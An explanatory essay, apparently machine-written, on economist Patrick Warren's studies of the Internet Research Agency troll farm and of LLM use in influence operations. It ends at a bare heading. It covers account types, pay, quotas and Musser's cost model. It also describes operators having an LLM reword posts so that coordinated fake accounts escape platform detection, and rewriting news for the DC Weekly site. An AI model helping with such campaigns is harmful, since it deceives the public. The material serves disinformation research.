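# Patrick Warren's economic view of state influence operations

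## Patrick Warren and the troll farm as a factory

Patrick Warren is an economist at Clemson University in South Carolina who studies how organizations work. He finished his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2008 and has been at Clemson since. His own page lists firms, bureaucracies, political parties and information operations as the organizations he studies, and the page of the *Media Forensics Hub*, the Clemson research group he helps run, adds armies. He turned to propaganda later in his career. His publications up to 2016 cover subjects such as outsourcing in hospitals, the workload of government contracting officers, and the military draft.

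In 2017 Warren began studying Russian trolls' tweets with Darren Linvill, a Clemson professor of communication. Their partnership became the Media Forensics Hub, which opened in May 2020 and studies online deception. Much of its work concerns state influence operations, which are covert, organized efforts by or for a government to shape what people at home or abroad discuss and believe.

The two men first studied the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St. Petersburg company that ran fake social media accounts for Russian state purposes and is best known for its work around the 2016 US election. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the company registered in July 2013, employed hundreds of people, and got its money from firms controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin that held Russian government contracts. In a 2018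 Technology Policy Institute podcast interview, *How Russian Twitter Trolls Influence Society and Elections with Patrick Warren*, Warren said that the IRA first promoted the government's line to Russians and targeted the West only after that had worked.

A troll account is a fake account run by a paid person, whereas software runs a bot. The troll account presents a persona, an invented identity with its own name, picture, opinions and history of posts.

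In their 2018 working paper *Troll Factories*, Linvill and Warren summed up the IRA's effort as "industrial". They wrote that it was "mass produced from a system of interchangeable parts", and that each class of part had a specialized function. They asked an organizational economist's question, how the IRA had arranged the work, and left aside what Russia wanted. In Clemson University's *National security agencies tap Clemson professors’ Russian trolling research*, Warren called the effort "a guerrilla marketing campaign", as opposed to espionage.

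Warren and Linvill took the paper to a conference of organizational economists in Stockholm in 2019, and the journal *Political Communication* published it the following year. In the published abstract, Linvill and Warren (2020) kept the "industrial" sentence word for word, widened the period to September 2009 through June 2018, and changed "radically different" to "different" when describing how behavior varied between types of account. The figures below all come from the working paper, which covers 19 June 2015 to 31 December 2017.

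### Recovering and sorting the tweets

In June 2018 the House Intelligence Committee released a list of 3,841 Twitter accounts linked to the IRA. Twitter had already suspended the accounts, and their tweets were no longer on the site. But Clemson had access to Social Studio, a Salesforce product that companies use to track what people write about them online, and its archive still held the tweets. Searching the archive for a suspended account was unreliable, but searching for the words "tweet from" plus the account's name worked. This search also returned tweets from accounts with similar names. For @Brooooke, it found ten such accounts. Linvill and Warren removed 17,980 tweets from accounts that weren't on the list.

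They then removed six accounts that were selling things (diet and exercise products, payday loans, essay writing), 18 that seemed to belong to ordinary people, 1,472 that tweeted mainly in languages other than English, mostly Russian, and 1,034 that did not tweet in the period. That left 1,875,029 tweets from 1,311 accounts. The rounder figures Warren gives in interviews, about 3 million tweets from about 3,500 accounts, include the other languages.

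Warren and Linvill sorted the accounts by reading them. They began without fixed categories and grouped accounts as patterns emerged in their hashtags, cultural references, links, favored candidates and names. Near the end they brought in an outsider to play devil's advocate. Warren told the Technology Policy Institute that Linvill had done most of the reading. The two could not classify 178 accounts, which had tweeted too little. They sorted the other 1,133 into five classes, the "account types" used in everything they have written since about the IRA's structure.

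As a check, each of them independently coded 50 accounts. Their agreement was .92 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, and they differed only over accounts with very few tweets. This high score shows that two people who had built the categories together could apply them consistently, but it doesn't show that anyone in St. Petersburg sorted accounts the same way.

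Right Trolls were the largest class. They posted nativist and populist messages under hashtags like #MAGA and supported Donald Trump once he won the nomination. @AmelieBaldwin, for example, retweeted the line "No, Russia didn't elect Donald Trump, the voters did" in December 2016. Right Trolls seldom mentioned taxes or abortion and often attacked moderate Republicans. Most had little identifying information beyond a profile picture, typically of an attractive young woman.

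Left Trolls wrote about identity, especially race. Many imitated the Black Lives Matter movement, as @Blacktivists did with "Justice is a matter of skin color in America." They attacked Hillary Clinton and, before the election, praised Bernie Sanders.

News Feeds posed as local news services, under names like @OnlineMemphis and @TodayPittsburgh, and shared real headlines. A typical one from @KansasDailyNews was "Barton County finds new revenue with oil well". A few, such as @todayinsyria, covered world affairs, often from a pro-Russian angle. Warren said in the 2018 interview that the local accounts puzzled him. In a preliminary count covering the couple of months before the election, about 3% of the headlines on a Baltimore account included the word "shooting", compared with about 1.5% in the outlets it copied from. He was unsure whether that was a big difference.

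Hashtag Gamers played a Twitter word game in which one person announces a hashtag and others complete it with jokes. One day in April 2017, @DonnieLMiller answered #OffendEveryoneIn4Words with both a fart joke and "undocumented immigrants are ILLEGALS."

Fearmonger accounts spread one invented story, that Walmart had sold salmonella-tainted turkeys from the poultry company Koch Foods for Thanksgiving 2015. "Poisoned #turkey on Thanksgiving?!" wrote @Peter_Downs_Up. Warren said that nobody picked up the story and the IRA gave up the method. He remembered about 30 such accounts, but the working paper has 122. Several had earlier behaved like Right Trolls, which made this the only class with turnover.

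### Output by type and by day

Linvill and Warren base their case that the troll farm worked like a factory more on when each type of account was active than on what it tweeted. In the table of their counts, the daily columns combine all accounts of a type, and the standard deviation measures how much individual days typically differ from the average.

| Account type | Accounts | Tweets | Mean tweets a day | Standard deviation |
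|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | 617 | 663,740 | 716 | 1,347 |
| Left Troll | 230 | 405,549 | 437 | 655 |
| News Feed | 54 | 567,846 | 613 | 380 |
| Hashtag Gamer | 110 | 216,895 | 234 | 610 |
| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | not given | not given |

The 54 News Feeds, about one account in twenty, produced some 30% of the tweets, at a rate the authors call quite consistent. Their standard deviation of 380 on a mean of 613 still allows for many slow days, but the Right Trolls' standard deviation is nearly twice their mean. In factory terms, the News Feeds resemble a production line left running, while the Right Trolls resemble capacity that managers turn up and down. The Hashtag Gamers varied most relative to their mean, in large part because they became busy in early 2016 and had almost stopped tweeting by the summer of 2017.

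The hourly record around particular events is more informative. On the evening of 5 October 2016, activity by the Hashtag Gamers spiked and then stopped. At noon UTC the next day, 3 p.m. in St. Petersburg, the political trolls started tweeting in huge volume, with Left Trolls more active than Right Trolls, and kept going for at least 14 hours. Their activity spiked again at about 8 a.m. UTC on the 7th. The News Feeds tweeted as usual throughout. About twelve hours after the second spike, WikiLeaks published the first of the emails stolen from John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman.

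Warren told the Technology Policy Institute that 6 October was the IRA's most active day in the data set, and that he and Linvill think the IRA knew the email release was coming. The trolls could not mention it beforehand, so they retweeted and tagged Sanders supporters who were already suspicious of Clinton, so that these people would be stirred up when the emails appeared. This is only a reasonable guess based on timing and targets, and Warren himself said it was a very crowded political weekend.

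Two weeks later, for the last presidential debate on 19 October, the Hashtag Gamers' activity spiked instead, with games such as #RejectedDebateTopics, while the other types did very little. In late July and early August 2017, the Right Trolls had an enormous burst of activity while the other types went quiet.

The authors conclude from this that the types "are not good substitutes for each other". In economics, a substitute is something that can do another thing's job. If Twitter bans an account, for instance, another account of the same type can replace it, but an account of a different type cannot. A manager who wants a debate mocked therefore uses the Hashtag Gamers, not the Left Trolls.

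The second half has better support than the first, although its formal test is weak. The Kruskal–Wallis test ranks all the daily totals and checks whether the four large types could share one distribution. It rejected that possibility (p < .001), but it would have done so even if one type simply tweeted more than another every day. The stronger evidence comes from the event windows, where the types rise and fall at different times and around different events.

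The claim that accounts of the same type were interchangeable is harder to accept as stated. Right Trolls sent an average of about 1,076 tweets per account, with a standard deviation of nearly 2,950, so a minority of very busy accounts must have sent much of the total. Some IRA accounts also plainly could not be replaced immediately by new ones. The indictment describes @TEN_GOP, which posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and gathered more than 100,000 followers.

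Linvill and Warren write that the IRA reallocated effort, but they measure this by counting tweets, and a retweet takes a second while a plausible joke may take minutes. Warren's description of the retweeting and tagging on 6 October suggests that working hours rose less that day than the large spike in tweets would imply.

### Specialized accounts and specialized workers

Linvill and Warren observed accounts, not the people running them. Their evidence therefore doesn't show whether the troll farm split specialized tasks among different people, as most factories do under a division of labor. One employee could write as an angry Texan in the morning and a Black activist in the afternoon, and each account would still look specialized.

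Warren did not rule this out. "The same operator might run accounts of all four types," he said in the 2018 interview. The working paper notes that on 12 September 2016 activity began with the Hashtag Gamers and moved on to the Right Trolls, and that on the 14th the order was reversed. The paper interprets this as operators working on one account type at a time. If that is right, the same operators switched between specialized accounts. However, separate teams working staggered hours would produce the same pattern, and the tweets alone cannot settle which explanation is correct.

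Documents from inside the company show how it was organized. According to the special counsel's report on Russian interference, which the U.S. Department of Justice published with redactions, the IRA had seven departments in 2013 and eighteen in 2014. The eighteen included finance, human resources, graphics, analytics, search engine optimization, information technology, separate departments for forums and the blogging site LiveJournal, two night shifts, and a department for US operations called "translator". By July 2016, according to the indictment, the translator project had more than eighty people. Some of them were Twitter specialists, according to the part of the special counsel's report excerpted as the *Mueller Report*.

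Former employees describe similar divisions of work. Meduza's *An ex St Petersburg troll speaks out* (2017) relays an interview that a man called "Max" gave to the Russian television channel Dozhd. Max had worked on the foreign desk, whose staff looked down on the "Russian desk" as a place for "bots and trolls". They had training in American arguments over taxes, guns and gay rights, and their managers fined them for crude posts. Vitaly Bespalov, in IBTimes UK's *Russian troll farm employee*, said he had worked on material against Ukraine while others handled the United States. Business Insider's *'Our task was to set Americans against their own government'* also mentions a "Facebook desk" and a "Department of Provocations".

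The IRA divided labor among its workers by target country, platform, technical function and hour of the day, but none of these lists includes a department for Right Trolls or for Hashtag Gamers. The five types may have matched teams within the translator project. The indictment says that one employee, Gleb Vasilchenko, came to head two sub-groups working on US politics, but it does not indicate how they differed.

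The evidence from inside the translator project is mixed. Prosecutors allege that Vadim Podkopaev did research and drafted content, while Vasilchenko posted content and maintained many accounts, which looks like a split between writing and publishing. But Irina Kaverzina ran several American personas herself, and in a 2017 email to a relative she wrote, "I created all these pictures and posts". That is closer to craft work than to an assembly line. Managers also gave guidance on the role each account should play, but the indictment distinguishes between a main account that posts and auxiliary accounts that promote it, which does not correspond to the five types.

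This evidence consists of a grand jury's allegations and former employees' recollections, and much of the testimony concerns 2014 and 2015, before the busiest period. The sources agree well enough to support the modest conclusion that "division of labor" fairly describes the IRA as a company. When applied to the five account types, the phrase describes how the accounts were divided, but whether the staff were divided the same way is an open question.

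### The accounts Twitter missed

All the tweets in Linvill and Warren's dataset come from accounts that Twitter found and closed, which Warren called "a big selection problem". The number of tweets drops sharply from the end of 2017, but Warren thought this was probably because Twitter had not yet caught the newer accounts. He doubted that the IRA had slowed down, since it had tweeted more in the year after the election than in the year before, and its accounts had become better at winning followers. By October 2018 he and Linvill were watching about twenty live accounts that they believed belonged to the IRA, but they lacked the internet traffic records to prove it.

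Twitter's selection of accounts could distort the factory picture as well as the totals. Warren suspected that Twitter had caught most of the accounts through their connections, because the IRA routed its traffic through a limited number of private networks in the United States. If so, the list would include many accounts that shared equipment and routine but few that a more careful team ran separately. Some of the uniformity might then reflect how Twitter found the accounts rather than how the IRA ran them.

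An earlier version of the list also wrongly included at least four real people with no link to the IRA, whom Linvill and Warren helped journalists to trace. The working paper's assumption that a person ran every remaining account is uncertain too. According to the *Mueller Report*, the IRA also operated a network of automated Twitter accounts to amplify existing content. Software could easily do what the News Feeds did, which was to copy local headlines all day. The analysis left out the 1,472 accounts that tweeted in other languages, which outnumbered the whole English sample.

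Later cases do not easily fill the gap. Spyscape's *Inside Russia's Notorious 'Internet Research Agency' Troll Farm* describes pro-Putin posts from early 2022 that Clemson and the news organization ProPublica analyzed. Activity dropped on weekends and Russian holidays, and Linvill said that every indicator they had pointed to the IRA. That schedule was one of the indicators, however, so the posts cannot also serve as new proof that the IRA kept office hours.

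In the working paper, Linvill and Warren also infer how the IRA was managed from what it produced. They concede that without better information about its goals they can hardly say what strategy drove the shifts between types. The indictment offers more direct evidence, at least for Facebook. In an internal review of 14 September 2016, somebody at the IRA criticized the specialist in charge of the group "Secured Borders" for posting too little against Clinton and told them it was "imperative to intensify" the attacks. Supervisors were checking posts and correcting staff, much as Linvill and Warren's account would lead one to expect.

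An efficiently run troll farm may still have no effect on its audience. Asked in 2018 whether the trolls had had the effect they wanted, Warren answered, "We have no such evidence." An economist would want to compare people the trolls reached with similar people they did not, before and after. Warren saw no clean way to find the second group on Twitter, because anyone active in politics might have been influenced indirectly. His interviewers had searched a sample of about 10,000 households for any that engaged with the tweets and found none. Cirone and Hobbs, in their study of the IRA's tweets, cite 2020 work by Bail and colleagues suggesting that the campaign did not polarize Americans. Warren had a subtler effect in mind, in which the trolls' attention encourages the most extreme real users to post more and so makes each side look worse to the other. In 2018 he described this idea as still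 "at the level of a hypothesis".

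## Personas, output targets and the cost of a post

A troll farm produces posts and personas. A post reaches readers quickly or not at all, so the farm has to keep producing new ones. A persona with followers takes months to build, but the operator can use it for thousands of posts. An economist would call the persona a capital asset, like a machine that a factory buys once and runs for years. This analysis applies ordinary economic reasoning to Linvill and Warren's findings, and it fits some of them better than others.

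The IRA's managers paid for personas as well as posts. The US Department of Justice alleged in its indictment that staff tried to turn invented Americans into "leader[s] of public opinion". According to the department's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against Elena Khusyaynova, chief accountant of the larger Prigozhin-funded effort, Project Lakhta, her budgets set aside money for "developing accounts" on Twitter. For the first half of 2018, she budgeted about $18,000 for that item and "bloggers" combined, out of a proposed total of more than $10 million. Most of a persona's cost was presumably the wages of the staff who wrote its posts.

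### How the trolls found an audience

In *Engaging with Others* (2020), Linvill and Warren studied how IRA accounts dealt with outsiders, meaning users with no link to the company. They used English-language tweets released by Twitter and follower counts from Social Studio. Of the five account types, only the Right Trolls, Left Trolls and Hashtag Gamers often replied to and retweeted outsiders, and their behavior changed as the accounts aged.

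A new account has no followers, so nobody sees what it posts. The trolls got around this by replying to prominent accounts in the community they wanted to join, a stage Linvill and Warren call "introduction". Over a Left or Right Troll's first 1,000 tweets, replies to outsiders fell from about 15% of the average account's output to less than 5%. Replies peaked in the fall of 2015, but the Right Trolls had a second burst in the summer of 2016, after a new batch of them appeared early that year. So how often an account replied seems to have depended more on its age than on the date.

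During the growth stage, which lasted until about August 2016, the trolls' output was roughly half original content and half retweets of outsiders. The average number of followers rose throughout for all three types. The median rose more slowly, especially for Left Trolls, which means a minority of accounts gained most of the followers. If personas are treated as capital, most of the IRA's capital was in those accounts.

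Friendliness seems to have helped the trolls. For a separate study, reported in Clemson News' *Clemson study is showing trolls win Twitter influence with 'honey,' not animus*, Warren and Linvill collected more than 200,000 tweets that mentioned a troll account in the month before the 2016 election. They and a colleague read a random 5,000 and found that 70% supported the troll. Warren said that trolls who fought with their followers got fewer retweets.

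The amplification stage began in mid-September 2016 for the Right Trolls and in early October for the Left Trolls. They posted much more, and retweets of outsiders rose to over 90% of their output and stayed there until many of the accounts stopped in May 2017. (The Hashtag Gamers never made this change.) The trolls retweeted more than 100,000 different outside accounts in this period. A retweet takes almost no effort to make, and its value to the operator comes from the followers who see it, so this was when the IRA used the audiences it had built.

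Linvill and Warren compared the accounts that the trolls retweeted with a random sample of accounts that other users had retweeted in tweets about Trump or Clinton. The accounts the trolls chose had fewer followers and were less likely to be verified. Linvill and Warren suggest that the IRA wanted to make obscure but useful people more prominent. The trolls may also have just retweeted whoever was active in the communities they had joined. The follower counts come from January 2019, more than two years after the retweets, so any followers these people gained from the retweets would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

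In 2018, Warren could not say whether the retweets did so. *Touched by Russian Trolls*, a seminar abstract (Warren 2019), estimates that the retweets led 25,000 amplified accounts to post about 3 million additional tweets and gain about 4 million additional followers in the month before the election, an average of 120 tweets and 160 followers each. The abstract calls the method a quasi-experiment but does not describe the comparison group. The estimates depend on that group, because politically active people would have tweeted more that October anyway. Linvill and Warren left these figures out of *Engaging with Others*, which appeared five months later, so they are best treated as provisional.

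### What @IamTyraJackson was worth

In a November 2019 essay for *Rolling Stone*, Warren and Linvill described the account @IamTyraJackson, which they believed the IRA's successors were running. On 22 August 2019 the account, then a few months old, got almost 290,000 likes for a tweet about the former football player Warrick Dunn, whose charity builds houses for single mothers. A typical tweet by Donald Trump, who had 67 million followers, got about 100,000. Dunn's former coach and the rapper Chuck D retweeted the account.

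The tweet was harmless, and Warren and Linvill call it a "Trojan horse" for gaining followers. Tyra and several associated accounts also tweeted about race and gender inequality, and one tweet about police targeting Black people in Las Vegas got more than 100,000 likes. Such accounts then attacked moderate politicians with lines like "Joe Biden doesn't deserve our votes!" Warren and Linvill say they believe the accounts were linked to Russia, based on how the accounts behaved.

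They say that somebody had "painstakingly built" the 20,000 followers of an earlier account, @PoliteMelanie, but they also call personas "interchangeable parts", which the factory quickly replaced with other "free-to-create" accounts after a shutdown. These descriptions seem to conflict, but both can be true because even a free account needs work to win an audience. How much a suspension harms the farm then depends on how long the replacement takes to catch up. Tyra took only months, but she was an unusual success, and the slow rise in median followers during the growth stage suggests that most replacements would have done much worse.

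A persona is also an unusual kind of capital because the platform may suspend it at any time. A factory owner who might lose a machine any day would want to run it hard while it lasted.

### Learning from the turkey story

In his 2018 interview with the Technology Policy Institute, Warren described the IRA's invented story of a Thanksgiving turkey poisoning as a failed experiment. The story was easy to disprove because, according to Warren, the company it named did not sell turkeys to Walmart, public health records showed no such outbreak, and the Koch brothers, whom the trolls blamed, had nothing to do with the company. Twitter soon closed the accounts, and Warren said the IRA then pushed stories that other people were already telling.

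The turkey story ran in November 2015, in the season when the other trolls were replying to outsiders most heavily, so the IRA was already building personas when the story failed. The failure can't have given its managers the idea of using personas, though it may have persuaded them to drop the alternative.

Warren's other evidence of learning was that the accounts gained many more followers per day and per action (a tweet or retweet) over time. The rate per action is stronger evidence, since an account that tweets more often should gain followers faster without any improvement in skill. He gave no figures for either rate.

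He also took the rise in tweets after the election as a sign that the managers thought they had been successful. If they were doing more and getting more productive, he said, "I don't know why you'd stop." Economists often reason this way about firms, which don't usually expand a line of business they think is failing.

But tweets are a poor measure of effort here, because from October 2016 the political trolls were mostly retweeting. Staff numbers, by contrast, fell. The IRA's American department had 80 to 90 employees at its peak in 2016 and about 50 in 2017, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Troll Factory Methods and Figures Revealed* (2017), which relayed an investigation by the Russian outlet RBC. According to the US Department of Justice, Khusyaynova's accounts showed that Project Lakhta spent about 720 million rubles ($12 million) in 2016 and 733 million in 2017, almost no change.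 Her planned monthly budget later rose, from 60 million rubles for February 2017 to 100 million for February 2018. These sums covered Russia, Ukraine and the European Union as well as the United States. Warren may be right that the managers were satisfied, but the 2018 budgets are better evidence of that than the tweets.

### Pay and output targets

Most of what outsiders know about pay at the IRA comes from job advertisements, leaked files and people who quit. BuzzFeed News' *Here Are Some Job Ads For The Russian Troll Factory* collected advertisements from 2014 and 2015, in which the duties of a social media specialist included growing an audience. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia’s Troll Army Hit America* drew on emails that hackers leaked in 2014. In RFE/RL's *One Professional Russian Troll Tells All*, Marat Burkhard described two months in a department that commented on the forums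 of Russian towns. The most recent account, Klochkova's *Cybertroops for the domestic front* (2022), described a day she worked at a different organization, Cyber Front Z, which hired people in St. Petersburg to defend the invasion of Ukraine in online comments.

| Workplace | Monthly pay | Output target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRA, 2014 plans | not given | 50 tweets and 50 news comments a day, plus Facebook posts | BuzzFeed |
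| IRA, 2014–15 advertisements | 40,000 rubles (about $700) | not given | BuzzFeed News |
| IRA forum department | 45,000 rubles | 135 comments per 12-hour shift | RFE/RL |
| Cyber Front Z, 2022 | 45,000 rubles | 200 comments per shift | Klochkova |

Another former employee gave RFE/RL a figure similar to Burkhard's, 45,000 rubles for about 120 comments. Burkhard said people who could write in foreign languages earned 65,000 rubles or more. They were probably scarce, because when Poliakoff and Toepfl examined 350 résumés that former IRA staff had posted on job sites, in *Prigozhin’s propaganda team* (2026), only 14.3% listed advanced English.

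Burkhard and the Cyber Front Z recruits both worked two days on and two days off, or about 15 shifts a month. Burkhard's pay at the IRA works out to about 22 rubles a comment, and the recruits' pay at Cyber Front Z to 15, not adjusted for inflation. Neither figure includes managers, rent or computers.

### Counting posts

A manager can count comments but can't see whether they changed anybody's mind. Warren couldn't see that either, even with almost 3 million tweets to work from. According to the economics of incentives, if an employer rewards the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers will put their effort there and neglect the rest. That argument comes from the general theory and not from Linvill and Warren's studies of the IRA, but the former employees' stories fit it well.

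Burkhard had to write at least 200 characters per comment and include set keywords without changing their grammatical endings. In his team of three, one played a critic of the government and the other two corrected him. "I think real people don't bother reading any of it at all," he said. At Cyber Front Z, the supervisor handed out ready-made accounts and asked for screenshots and a count of the comments at the end of the day. Nobody there had a reason to spend an hour making "Steven Seleznev", one of Klochkova's two identities, worth following.

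Quotas are sometimes reasonable. RFE/RL reported that one of the topics Burkhard's department pushed rose to the top of Yandex, the Russian search engine, with few comments from anybody else. If the aim was to influence search results, the keywords were the output that mattered, so it made sense to count them.

Managers needed other measures for personas. Under the leaked 2014 plans, each worker had to win 500 subscribers in the first month, and the indictment alleges that the IRA tracked the size of American political groups online and how many responses their posts got. Follower counts are a closer measure of influence than post counts, but workers can inflate them too, and Project Lakhta's budget paid for software that generated followers.

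The IRA also relied on supervision. Burkhard saw a salary list on which managers earned 70,000 to 80,000 rubles for reading comments like his, and the company fined people 500 rubles for being a minute late. The good pay probably helped, because workers who can't easily match their wages elsewhere have more to fear from dismissal. Vitaly Bespalov told Time that the 45,000 rubles he earned was well above the starting salary in journalism.

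The accounts of bonuses are hard to reconcile. A former employee told The Moscow Times (2017) that someone who stayed long enough could earn 80,000 to 90,000 rubles a month with bonuses for hitting quotas and for good work. But the September 2016 budget in the indictment included only about one million rubles for bonuses, out of more than 73 million. Spread over hundreds of employees, that would not have doubled many people's pay.

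Managing by numbers continued after the IRA. In *From Faking Online Content to Orchestrating Its Creation by Public Workers*, Poliakoff (2025) found that the Patriot Media Group, which absorbed the IRA's activities, put "metrics-driven propaganda" ahead of journalistic standards.

### Musser's cost model

Wages and quotas determine what a post costs, so they can be used to estimate how much a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text on instruction, would save. The cost model used here comes from Musser (2023), *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, not from Warren. It starts from the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more post. If a worker earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour, each post costs w/L dollars.

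Musser used several of the reports described above to set ranges for the wage, w ($1.41 to $9.53), and output, L (5 to 25 posts), then drew values at random from both. The cost of a post averaged $0.44 and ranged from $0.06 to $1.91. The average is higher than the $0.36 found by dividing the middle wage by the middle output, because slow writers raise the cost of a post by more than fast writers lower it.

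The low end of L, the number of posts a worker writes per hour, comes from the 2014 leak. Musser divided 50 tweets by a working day of eight to ten hours and got 5 to 6.25 an hour. But the leaked plans also called for 50 comments on news articles and some Facebook posts. If one person did all of this, the true rate was at least 10 an hour, and Musser's average cost per post is too high. His figures for pay and output at Cyber Front Z imply a cost of only about 6 to 14 cents a comment.

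With an LLM, a person reads drafts instead of writing. Musser assumed that reviewing is a times faster than writing, so each draft costs w/(aL) in wages, plus a computing cost, IC. Only a share p of the drafts is usable, so the operator pays for 1/p drafts to get one post:

(w/(aL) + IC)/p

In an illustrative case with w = $4, L = 10, a = 5, p = 0.5 and IC = $0.01, a post written by hand costs $4/10, or $0.40. With the LLM, each draft costs $0.08 in wages and $0.01 in computing. Half the drafts are unusable, so each usable post costs $0.18, which is 55% less than one written by hand.

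Because computing is so cheap, the LLM saves money roughly whenever a is greater than 1/p. In the example, it would still save money if just over one draft in five were usable. Musser let a range from 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers using AI, and found an average break-even point of one usable draft in four. If three in four were usable, he estimated that the LLM would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

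Musser also asked whether AI companies could remove this advantage by catching propagandists and closing their accounts. If operators had no other model to use, a company would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make them return to writing by hand. But an operator who can download a slightly worse model for free will switch to it, which limits the added cost to about $740,000 over 10 million posts. Training a new model from scratch, which Musser estimated would have a fixed cost of $4.6 million, would save the operator money only beyond roughly 410 million posts.

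The computing prices in the model are now out of date. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.00006 per token (a word or piece of a word) for its best model, or about a quarter of a cent for a 40-token post. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, compared prices for producing ten news articles a day for a month. A Chinese content service would charge about $4,500, while using Google's Gemini would cost $0.30, or a tenth of a cent per article. Readers in their experiments took 59% of Gemini's texts for human writing. At Gemini's rate, a short post costs about $0.00005, roughly a fiftieth of the 2023 price. In late 2026, text of that quality costs at most this much.

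In the worked example, however, computing at that price lowers the cost of a post only from 18 cents to 16, because the rest is the reviewer's wage. Letting the LLM post without anyone checking saves much more, and Musser thought that would already work for campaigns meant only to distract, where the quality of each post hardly matters.

The model covers posts but not personas. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the content, and that reaching an audience costs extra. He also doubts that every propagandist will care about the savings. Because it is hard to tell whether propaganda works, a government office that writes its own may be under little pressure to cut costs. If the office's standing depends on how many people it employs, it also has a reason to keep its writers.

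## What cheaper AI content changes

Musser's model estimates how much money an LLM saves an operator who already pays people to write posts. Warren expected cheaper text to change other things, including who runs influence operations and how easy they are to detect. He listed the changes in mid-2024 on CXOTalk, an online interview show about business technology, in episode 844, *How AI-Driven Disinformation Works (and How to Stop It)*.

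### Warren's list

Warren first discussed speed, using the example of invented stories that Russian operators pass through a chain of outlets to hide their origin. He said operators who once managed one or two such stories could now manage 38 in six months (Linvill counted 36 in the same interview). They could translate the stories quickly and put them on many fake websites at once, and a story could become a popular topic within weeks instead of years. But Warren credited "various technologies" for this, only some of them AI. Cheap websites and social media would have sped these stories up without any LLM.

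LLMs also help operators hide that many accounts are posting the same message. If hundreds of accounts post identical text, a platform can find them all by searching for it. Warren described a campaign in which hundreds of fake accounts imitated one real person so that nobody could find the real account. The operators had an LLM, probably ChatGPT, reword each post. He compared the rewordings to chaff, the strips of foil that aircraft drop to confuse radar.

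Warren's claim about targeting has less support. He said that an LLM lets an operator send each reader a different version of the same message, but his example was a fake news site whose operators had told the LLM to make pharmaceutical companies look bad. That site gave all its readers the same slant, which partisan editors have always been able to do.

The trend Warren put first was that LLMs had become "off the shelf for anyone". He said that early on he had seen essentially only state actors using them, but that small-time fraudsters now did too. Fraudsters may have been early users as well. In *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs*, Menczer recalls that he and his colleagues at Indiana University looked for AI-written bot accounts in mid-2023 and found more than a thousand promoting cryptocurrency scams.

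### New entrants in the 2024 election

Warren was nervous about the 2024 US election because running an influence campaign had become "basically turnkey", even for people with few technical skills. He expected many more non-state actors than in 2022.

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described at least 686 accounts on X that used an LLM to reply to other people's posts. The accounts posted more than 130,000 replies between January and September 2024. They supported Trump, attacked four Democratic Senate candidates and backed the losing candidates in two Republican primaries. A foreign government seemed unlikely to care about those primaries or about North Carolina's voter identification law, so Linvill and Warren thought a domestic campaign was "possible, if not likely".

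This supports Warren's forecast about non-state actors, but not his point about skill. He and Linvill thought a lone enthusiast was very unlikely to be responsible, given the number of accounts, the care in their design and the technical expertise involved. A researcher quoted by DW said a different AI bot network aimed at the election "could also easily be the work of just one person", or of a group. If specialists can't tell whether a network is run by one person or a team, nobody can count the new entrants with much confidence.

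The 686 accounts had little visible success. By mid-September, their replies had received 5,584 likes and reposts in total, about one for every 23 posts. But a typical reply got several dozen views, because people reading the original post saw it underneath. At 30 views each, the replies would have had about 4 million views. Linvill and Warren judged the network cheaper to run than the troll farms of 2016 and 2020, although they had no figures for its costs.

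Later assessments are less dramatic than the forecast. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says 2024 "was supposed to be" the first AI election. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika, found that AI had made influence operations faster and larger but that their content remained low in quality. Some new entrants just want clicks. In March 2026, Meta removed 13 Facebook pages after the news agency AFP asked about them. The pages belonged to a network in Vietnam that published AI-generated clickbait about Australian politics. According to AFP's report in The Globe Post (2026), low labor and electricity costs had long supported click farming in Vietnam.

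Warren correctly predicted that non-state actors would use LLMs in the election. It is still unknown whether there were "a lot" of them, because he and Linvill documented one network and did not determine how many others there were.

### What happened at DC Weekly

The best measurements of how an LLM affected a real operation come from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. Its Russian operators used it to pass on invented stories, mostly about Ukraine, and filled the rest of the site with ordinary news so that it looked genuine. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which Linvill and Warren co-wrote, analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, or about 94 a day. The study used posts downloaded before the BBC and the Hub exposed the site that December.

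Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They often replaced the source's name with DC Weekly's. From that day on, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles that other outlets had published on the same day. Most of the source articles now came from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

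Output rose sharply after the switch, but it had fallen a long way in the two months before, so comparing the weeks on either side of 20 September would exaggerate the change. Wack and colleagues therefore compared the new output with the busier period before the lull, and found 2.4 times as many articles a day. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a jump at a cutoff date, and found a significant one. That method usually relies on the weeks closest to the cutoff, which include the lull, so the 2.4-fold increase is the safer estimate.

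The rise in output is odd, because copying and pasting takes seconds. In Musser's model the LLM replaces a paid writer, but DC Weekly had none. An article may have cost slightly more after the switch to an LLM, since the operators now had to pay for computing.

A likelier explanation is that the operators had been short of articles to copy. Wack and colleagues point out that the few hyperpartisan sites the operators had been using published a limited number of articles on a limited range of topics. With an LLM, the operators could rewrite mainstream or Russian-language articles with the slant they wanted, so they had far more to choose from. Wack and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits both the growth in output and the change of sources.

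The study can't show that the LLM alone caused the growth. Warren and his coauthors did not observe the site's costs, and they concede that other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time. A new budget or a new manager could explain both the switch to an LLM and the extra articles, and a reorganization could explain the lull. The study also doesn't measure how much a troll farm with salaried writers would save by using an LLM, because DC Weekly was not one.

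### A wider range of topics

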